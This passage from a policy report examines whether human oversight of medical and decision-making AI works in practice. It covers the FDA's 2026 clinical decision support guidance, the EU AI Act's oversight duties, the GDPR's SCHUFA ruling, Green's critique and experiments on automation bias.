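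A second doctor's review of the case was not enough. Unlike her, the outside reviewer did not work for Cigna. An appeal also lets the patient and his own doctor supply records and arguments that the first reviewer never saw, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It covered 19 insurers with about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they appealed. The reversal rate for naviHealth's denials was 97 per cent. These figures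 don't measure nH Predict's performance, because UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023.

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. The 95 per cent reversal rate for nursing facilities therefore suggests that something went wrong in the first reviews, not that insurers grant nearly every appeal.

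Most patients who are denied care don't appeal, so they never find out whether they would have won. Of every 1,000 nursing-facility denials, about 180 were appealed and 171 of those were reversed. If only a quarter of the 820 unchallenged denials were wrong, 205 patients were wrongly refused care and never appealed, more than the number who won. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal denials made with PxDx. Howrigon said that insurers know when a patient will complain but still pay, as many would with a bill of a few hundred dollars.

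An audit can include denials that patients didn't appeal, because the auditor chooses which denials to examine. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* estimated from a sample of files that 21 per cent of one plan's denials in 2023 broke at least one federal or state rule. The violations included late notices and failures to consult the patient's provider, so they don't show that the plan should have approved the care. An auditor would need independent doctors to read the medical records to determine whether it should have.

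If doctors spent 15 minutes reviewing each of 400 randomly chosen PxDx denials, they could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. The review would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors spent signing all 300,000 denials.

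## The US exemption for software a doctor can check

Some states require a doctor's review before an insurer can refuse care on medical grounds. US medical device law relies more on the doctor's review. If a doctor can check a program's recommendations, its maker may be able to sell it without any check by a regulator.

The regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The maker of a device often has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it, and must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

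1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

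The review criterion justifies the exemption. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the doctor the symptoms, the earlier prescriptions and the guideline it used. If the guideline doesn't fit this patient, she can see that and choose another drug. Because she has a chance to catch a mistake before it does any harm, a second check by the FDA seems less necessary. If the program shows only the name of the drug, she has little to check, and the FDA keeps its authority over the product.

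However, the criterion concerns whether the maker intends the software to let a doctor check its recommendations. It does not require any doctor to do this, or anyone to measure how many errors such checks catch. Makers decide for themselves whether their products qualify, though the FDA can disagree later.

The FDA recommends that makers identify the data a program uses, describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. Following this advice could have prevented the error in the dosing example. An 80-kilogram patient weighs about 176 pounds, and a doctor who saw "weight: 176 kg" beside the recommended dose would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. A screen that showed only the final dose would not meet the criterion.

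Because of the rule about images, the exemption doesn't closely follow how easily a doctor can check the output. Mammography software remains a device even though the radiologist can see the whole image. A program that proposes diagnoses from written notes may be exempt, even though its proposals are harder to check.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA publishes non-binding guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It took a strict view in September 2022 (FDA, 2022) and replaced it with a more lenient one on 6 January 2026 (FDA, 2026).

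| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a particular condition | Makes the software a device | Can receive the same leniency |
| Urgent decisions | Make the software a device, because it directs the doctor instead of advising her | Make the software a device, because the doctor has too little time to review the basis |
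| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and under time pressure | More likely under time pressure |

The FDA's leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation is a weaker protection than the statutory exemption. Such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA has said it does not intend to act against it. The agency could later reverse that policy without Congress.

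In one FDA example, a program predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Under the 2022 guidance, the program was a device however well its maker explained the score, because the FDA counted any risk score for a specific condition as a diagnostic output. Under the 2026 guidance, the maker can sell the same program without FDA review if the doctor can check the basis for the score.

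Small changes to the program would put it back under FDA regulation. If it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, it would be a device under both versions. It would also be a device if it used genetic data whose relevance nobody had established. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device under both versions too, because a doctor who has to act at once can't study its reasoning first.

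The FDA also shortened its list of examples of devices. The 2022 list included a program that identified a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy. The 2026 list of exempt software includes a very similar program, which uses the same information to tell a doctor that a patient is in the group a drug is approved for. A program that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction was on the 2022 list of devices but is not on the 2026 one.

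The FDA was stricter earlier because of automation bias. It argued in 2022 that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it than a doctor who sees several options. The 2026 guidance still defines automation bias and warns that urgency makes it worse, but it drops that argument. The FDA did not argue that doctors had become better at resisting single answers. The original argument also lacked strong medical evidence, since the FDA cited a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference.

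### The case for relaxing the rules

Critics had long complained that the FDA was adding conditions Congress never wrote. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that these critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the attorney Brad Thompson attacked the 2022 rule on urgent decisions for the same reason. The critics have a point, because the Act mentions neither lists of options nor urgency. The FDA's new argument about urgency is closer to the Act's text, because a doctor without time to review the basis for a recommendation will probably rely on it.

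The 2022 rule on single recommendations could also produce worse software. A company could bring its product closer to the exemption by adding a second option, even an inferior one. For example, when only one antibiotic suits a patient, a doctor shown two might choose the wrong one.

Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

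### Objections

The new leniency applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate, but the software itself may rule out the others. If it wrongly dismisses a second diagnosis, the doctor sees one recommendation and nothing on the screen prompts her to consider the alternative. Neither she nor the FDA would know that the leniency should not apply.

The FDA also reduced what makers should disclose. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* notes that a summary of a program's "general approach" is now enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the logic or methods. A busy doctor may be more likely to read the shorter description, but it may leave out the detail that would have revealed a problem.

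Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Their example is an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. It may soon suggest diagnoses from a conversation the doctor does not remember closely, so she could read its stated reasons without noticing that it had misheard the patient.

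They also argue that making an output explainable is not enough, because nobody knows how much information to give a doctor, or when. A short list of diagnoses might omit the important one, while a long list might bury it or lead to unnecessary tests. Their article is an opinion piece in which they call for trials to settle these questions. Those trials would often need data that the companies selling the tools have no duty to share.

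### What the FDA has proposed since

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance or draft guidance. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is considering two scales for judging risk. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

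Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) places a cardiovascular risk score at the lowest level of the first scale, "non-directive" information. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, adds that the FDA would look at what an output does in practice. A program that tells a patient to change her insulin dose would be no less directive if it also told her to talk to her doctor. Software for patients might rank as riskier because patients can't check its output, so the FDA still treats a professional's ability to check the output as a safeguard.

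The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could rerun their tests periodically, and independent clinicians could review samples of real outputs. This would help detect errors that no doctor could see in a single case.

Exempt software might get none of this monitoring. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to exclude from the new framework any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it would leave exempt products with no regulatory review before or after launch. The FDA has not decided. It received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*) and plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the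 coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Whether seeing the basis helps

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can also tell when the recommendation is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

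Some of the cases came with predictions from an AI model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of these predictions, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without an explanatory heatmap. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
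|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not undo the harm from the biased model. They may have reduced it by about 2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in harm to a 7-point reduction. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped.

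This tests the exemption only indirectly, because software that reads X-rays can't qualify for it. A doctor can also probably learn more from a written explanation that names the guideline and laboratory results behind a recommendation than from a heatmap.

In a later experiment, Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. The AI explained its advice either by marking the relevant area of the X-ray or by showing similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8 per cent of the time with the marked area and 85.3 per cent with the similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6 and 26.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Marking the area helped physicians accept good advice more than showing similar images did, but there was no sign that it helped them reject bad advice.

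In a setting closer to clinical practice, Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care doctors choosing drug doses in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors looked longer at the AI's recommendations when these were unsafe, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd. But they did not look noticeably longer at the explanations, which were meant to help them work out what was wrong. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much they had looked at them, so a maker that only surveys its users could misjudge how much attention the explanations get.

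None of these experiments involved real patients, and some other evidence is more favourable. In Pesapane's small mammography study, heatmaps halved how often radiologists followed altered advice. In the later trial of doctors using ChatGPT, accuracy ratings for each recommendation also improved diagnoses. Doctors could see from the ratings which recommendations to doubt, which may be more useful than a reason for every recommendation.

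An explanation should help most when the mistake is in something the doctor already knows about, such as a patient's weight or an old diagnosis. It should help less when the model weighs correct facts wrongly. If the heart-risk program underestimates the danger of smoking, the doctor can confirm that the patient smokes and still not know that the score is too low. The FDA recommends that makers disclose how their programs performed in studies, but a doctor can't tell from good average results whether this patient's score is wrong.

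### Four loops instead of one

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data and software, proposes a broader form of oversight. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes four "loops" in which people should be involved:

| Loop | What people do there | In the heart-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to develop the tool | Family doctors say which information they usually have during a visit |
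| Clinical | A clinician interprets the output and accepts, changes or overrides it | A doctor considers one patient's score |
| Governance | An organisation decides what to deploy, where, and on what evidence | A hospital tests the program on its own records before buying it |
| Learning | Someone monitors performance, audits errors and manages updates | An analyst compares last year's scores with what happened to the patients |

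AMIA argues that "Clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction. Clinicians are also usually expected to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it, though their years of training are in medicine, not computing. The FDA's review criterion covers only the clinician's oversight, but the information the FDA recommends that makers disclose could also help a hospital decide what to buy.

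The proposal keeps part of the idea behind the exemption. AMIA says that decision support with a clinician in the loop is generally seen as lower risk, and wants the strictest regulation for fully autonomous systems. That is consistent with its other claims, since a weak check is usually better than none. But if a product is risky only because of a design flaw, its maker could avoid the strictest regulation by having a doctor approve the output, even if the doctor had no way to find the flaw.

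AMIA gives no evidence that hospitals with all four loops harm fewer patients. The loops also need staff, which a small hospital may not have, and an organisation could fill the governance loop with a committee that approves everything. AMIA wants federal law to make oversight enforceable, but it leaves liability for policymakers to address later.

### Whether hospitals monitor these tools

Many hospitals already do some of this work. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. In 2024, 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after launch, according to the federal office for health information technology. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to use these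 tools or to evaluate them.

These figures come from the hospitals themselves and don't show how thorough the monitoring was. A hospital that ran one check after installing a program might give the same answer as one that compares predictions with outcomes every month. The surveys also covered predictive models in general, including many that are not exempt from FDA rules.

One check is not enough, because a program can become less accurate without anyone changing it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) explains that models can deteriorate when a hospital's patients, treatments or record-keeping change. It also cites a review of 21 studies of AI in intensive care, about three-quarters of which had not tested their models on outside data.

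A hospital can check a model's scores against what happened to its patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) did this for a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, while generating alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. A doctor who carefully checked every alert could have discovered that many were false, but she would have learned nothing from them about the patients the model missed.

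The same is true of errors in risk scores. Suppose the heart-risk program gives 400 of a hospital's patients a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack within a year, when the true figure is 20 per cent. The hospital would expect 40 heart attacks and find about 80, which would be very unlikely if the scores were right. A doctor with ten of these patients would expect one heart attack and see about two. Even if the scores were accurate, there would be about a one in four chance that two or more of her patients had a heart attack, so she would have little reason to suspect the program. If the program is exempt, federal device law does not require its maker or the hospital to compare the expected and actual totals.

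## The EU duty of human oversight and the case against relying on it

US law can exempt medical software from regulation because a doctor can check it, whereas the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, data quality and risk management. The Act applies these requirements to "high-risk" AI, a category that covers many systems used in medicine, hiring, lending and policing.

### What the AI Act requires

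Suppose a hospital buys software that uses ward patients' records to score each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a nurse when the score is high. The Act calls the company that made the software the provider and the hospital the deployer, and makes each partly responsible for oversight.

The current text of the law, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build safeguards into the product, specify steps for the hospital to take, or do both. In every case, the overseers must be able to do five things.

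| What Article 14 asks for | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | The nurse knows that the scores are less accurate just after surgery |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a low score may lead her to overlook a patient who looks ill |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows how much risk a score of 8 represents |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can dismiss an alert, or call a doctor without one |
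| Stop the system safely | The ward manager can switch it off, and the nurses go back to checking every patient themselves |

Switching off the software is safe only if every nurse on the ward knows about it. Otherwise they may take the lack of alerts as a sign that their patients are well.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the company's instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the software is putting patients at risk, it must stop using it and tell the company and the authorities. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals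 by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

This division makes sense, because only the company can change the alert screen and only the hospital can give a nurse time to read it. But neither article specifies how many of the software's errors the nurse should catch, or requires anyone to measure how many she does catch. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since planted errors in Qazi's trial still misled doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output.

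For software that identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

### Delays and exceptions

The two articles do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Dennstädt and colleagues also cite an EU study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act.

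| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The sepsis software would probably be a medical device of this kind, so the later date would apply. Even after that date, the Act would not cover a model already on the market unless its design changed significantly, so the company could go on selling identical copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but for other customers the company would have a reason to avoid redesigning its product. Nurses might then be left with an alert screen that is known to be confusing.

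The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for medical devices and some other products, but only if existing law on those products protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where to do this. It can't limit Article 26 in the same way, so the hospital will still have to appoint competent overseers. However, the Omnibus weakened a separate duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

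### When a person's role is too small to count

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance when the person has explicitly consented.

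The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect that most uses of AI fall outside the rule because a person is involved at some stage. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to mentioning a human to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be.

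In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed the loophole. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts. Banks used the scores when deciding whom to lend to. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though a bank employee appears to make the lending decision. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

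Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the bank could point to its employee and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, so Article 22 would apply to neither. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

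The court considers how much influence the score has, so a person's signature is not enough to avoid the rule. On this reasoning, an insurer's doctor who approved every denial that software proposed would be hard to count as the decision-maker. The court did not say how often a person must depart from a score, and no percentage would settle the question. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its employees may be copying the score, or they may have read each application and found that the score was usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know what the employees looked at and whether they could have approved the loan.

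The AI Act gives organisations less reason to add a person for show, because a high-risk system normally stays high-risk however many people review its output. However, for some of the uses the Act lists, a system that only performs a "preparatory task" for a human assessment can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. A company may therefore still gain by describing its software as preparation for somebody else's decision, which is close to the description the court rejected in SCHUFA's case.

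### Green's argument

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these rely on people to do something they can't. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he collected 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials must remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

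Green understands why governments like these policies. Algorithms promise consistency, while a judge or social worker can respond to the circumstances of one person. Putting an official in charge of an algorithm seems to offer both. He argues against this compromise in three steps:

1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies ask of them.
2. Requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the officials who use them.
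3. Governments should therefore rely mainly on institutional oversight, which settles whether an agency may use an algorithm at all.

The second step depends on the first. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". If reviewers can't tell a good match from a bad one, the condition protects nobody, but the agency can still say that it complied. When someone is wrongly arrested, the reviewer can be blamed for approving the match, much as the test operator was blamed for Uber's fatal crash.

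It is harder to show that oversight rules lead governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. Some agencies might have used the same algorithm without a reviewer, and in those cases the rule did little harm and may have done some good. Green's criticism applies best to laws like the GDPR, where adding a person can remove a restriction, and less well to the AI Act, where the company has to meet the other requirements whether or not a person can catch mistakes.

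Green proposes an alternative to banning algorithms or letting them run alone. An agency would have to go through two stages before using one in important decisions. In the first, it must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It must not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must present evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its reasons and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved them.

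Suppose a welfare agency wants an algorithm to help its officials decide which claims to investigate. It could test them on several hundred old cases with known outcomes, with errors planted in some of the algorithm's recommendations. Say the officials are right 82 per cent of the time alone and 86 per cent with the algorithm, which is right 90 per cent of the time by itself. The officials decide better with the algorithm's help but still do worse than the algorithm alone. If oversight counts as working only when it improves on the algorithm alone, the agency fails Green's first stage and has to go back to the officials alone, the least accurate of the three options.

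Green could reply that other things matter besides accuracy, since people have a claim to have somebody consider their circumstances and an algorithm's errors might fall mostly on one group. He could also tell the agency to improve the arrangement, for instance by limiting which recommendations officials may change. Both replies are reasonable, but they would sometimes require an agency to accept more mistakes for the sake of individual attention. One advantage of the second stage is that the agency would have to admit this in public.

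Public approval has weaknesses too. Most people can judge whether it is acceptable to predict child neglect from records of benefit claims, but fewer can judge a validation study. A majority may also approve an algorithm whose errors fall on a minority. By Green's own standard, before governments rely on public review, they should also want evidence that it catches bad algorithms.

Johannes Walter's policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) made a narrower proposal while the EU was still debating the AI Act. It called for tests of human oversight and argued that nobody should rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The EU did not include such a test in Article 14. The Act's closest equivalent to Green's first stage is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must carry out before using many of the listed systems. They must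 describe how humans will oversee the system, but they don't have to prove that this oversight works or wait for public approval.

### Can people do what these laws ask?

The experiments with radiologists and doctors give some support to Green's first premise. The European Commission's research centre tested it outside medicine in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people oversee AI in hiring and lending. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants with the help of recommendations from an AI programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

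The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, reported that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. An earlier post by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". These findings are compatible, because people who follow few recommendations from either system aren't showing automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, but they still aren't separating good advice from bad.

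The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, although the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. Changing the software therefore achieved what adding a person to the discriminatory version had not. This fits Green's view that the important choice is which system an organisation adopts. However, these job and loan decisions were experimental scenarios, and people might take more care when they have to defend a real decision to a manager or a rejected applicant.

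*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and had a more encouraging result. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. To help, software gives the case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. For some of the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

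After the county introduced the software, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores, and the workers did not know which ones were wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The software would have acted on every error if the county had let it decide alone, but the workers were less likely to follow it when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

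The workers did not catch all of the wrong scores. The study also counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software would have calculated from correct data. It therefore shows that people noticed malfunctions in the software. It can't show whether they would have noticed if the software had worked as designed but underestimated the danger to a particular kind of family.

The two studies differ in what the overseer had to notice. A call worker had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so a score of 3 for a family with several earlier investigations would have looked odd. A bank employee would not have found it odd for the AI to recommend a man over a similarly qualified woman, because either choice could be reasonable. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone counts how often the AI recommended the man across hundreds of applications.

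Green's first premise is therefore too broad if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all. People can catch some errors about an individual when they have their own information about that individual. They are much worse at detecting a pattern of errors across many cases, which is what worries legislators when they write about discrimination.

### The argument in healthcare

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar case about medicine in a viewpoint in *The Lancet* in June 2026. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary, which describes human oversight of medical AI "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. AI can spread existing healthcare inequalities on a scale no single doctor could. A lone reviewer who is supposed to be neutral can miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups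 at once. And clinicians don't have the time or freedom to question the output properly.

Lone reviewers struggle to detect patterns of error, partly because each sees too few similar cases. In a year, a nurse might look after only two older women with sepsis who speak little of the local language. Even if the software missed sepsis in half of all such patients, she would have no grounds to suspect a pattern, however fair-minded she was.

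The viewpoint proposes three remedies. Clinicians should treat AI output as one contribution to a discussion about the patient, instead of as an answer to approve or reject. Communities should have their own governing bodies for medical AI, with the power to suspend harmful systems. The law should move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these tools.

The remedies address different failures. Discussion between colleagues could bring out facts the software lacks, but it takes longer than a quick check, and the viewpoint identifies lack of time as one of the problems. A community body could act on harm to a particular group, provided the hospital gave it results broken down by group. Moving liability would give hospitals and companies a reason to look for such harm themselves. The viewpoint argues for these changes but does not test them.

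It also points out that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for so many patients that oversight by a constantly available human is unrealistic and may add to the risk. One alternative is Penda's arrangement in Nairobi, where the software checks the clinician.

### What effective oversight would take

Some researchers accept most of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. If oversight fails because people lack what they need, organisations could try to supply it. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

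- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the situation.
- Self-control: she is able to act on her own judgment, which exhaustion or stress might prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she actually wants to reduce the risks that she is there to reduce.

They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. If they are right, an overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an error is ineffective, and for the same reason an organisation can't fairly blame her for it. A hospital that wants to hold its nurses responsible for the software's mistakes must first give them what they need to catch those mistakes.

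Most laws assume that the overseer has the right intentions, so this condition is easy to overlook. In interviews for the hiring and lending study, professionals reported putting their company's interests ahead of fairness. More training or a better display would not make them an effective check on discrimination.

Oversight can fail even when the conditions are met. The experienced radiologists in Taib's experiment could see the whole image, were free to disagree with the software and presumably wanted to find every cancer, yet they missed tumours that they had found without it. A hospital can't use the conditions to predict whether oversight will work if every missed error is taken as proof that one of them was unmet. That is the problem with saying that these radiologists lacked epistemic access because the software had drawn their attention elsewhere.

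The framework by Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Markus Langer from the 2024 paper, avoids this problem by judging oversight by its results, namely whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find and correct its mistakes. In synergy, they trust good outputs and correct bad ones so well that people and AI together do better than either alone.

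Article 14 requires only the first two of these. That is probably wise, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no such synergy on average in their meta-analysis. But a hospital that never compares their results can't know whether its overseers are correcting mistakes or adding new ones.

### On a hospital ward

Whether the sepsis software's overseers can meet these conditions depends partly on which errors they are looking for. Suppose a clinician oversees a model with the error rates that the University of Michigan found in Epic's, for 100 patients who each stay five days. Six of the patients develop sepsis, and the model alerts her to two of them, along with 16 patients who don't have it.

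If each of the 18 patients triggers one alert, she receives three or four a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes a little over half an hour. She can examine the patient, look at the blood results and decide whether the alert is justified. For false alarms, she therefore has the power and the access that Sterz and her co-authors describe.

To find the four patients the model missed, she would have to examine the 82 who never triggered an alert. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 14 hours a day. She has the authority to examine any of them but not the time. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a Duke Health commentary, lists time as one of four conditions for meaningful oversight, along with knowledge, authority and a practical ability to intervene.

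Even dismissing a false alarm may be difficult. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, gives the example of a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that AI has flagged as probable cancer. To override the AI, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. Agreeing takes less effort and carries less legal risk. On the ward, a clinician at the end of a night shift might order antibiotics for a patient she believes to be well in order to close the alert. The hospital could make this less likely by letting her dismiss an alert with one line of explanation.

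Lack of training is another practical obstacle. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, van Voorst drew on discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers. She found that oversight deteriorated when clinicians lacked digital skills, and that responsibility for algorithmic decisions fell unevenly. Wards that depend on temporary staff would have particular trouble, because someone working a single shift may never have seen the software.

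Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight among several people. In their head-scan example, a senior radiologist audits the decisions of the doctors who use the software, using another program that records diagnoses. Clinical safety officers watch for changes in the software's accuracy, and the hospital sets aside time for the work. Article 26 allows this because it leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, and a safety officer can be one of the people they appoint.

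The officer could look for cases the sepsis software missed without examining anyone. If the ward always had 100 patients, about 600 would pass through it in a month, and about 36 would develop sepsis. Comparing the records of those 36 with the scores the software gave them might take an afternoon, and would show that it had missed about 24. She would then need the authority to lower the alert threshold or switch the software off, and the hospital would need enough nurses to manage either the extra alerts or the return to manual checks.

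## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

On a hospital ward, a clinician decides what to do about each alert, but Utah is testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them. American regulators had already accepted one medical AI system that works without a doctor's check, though for a much narrower task.

### The precedent of an eye test

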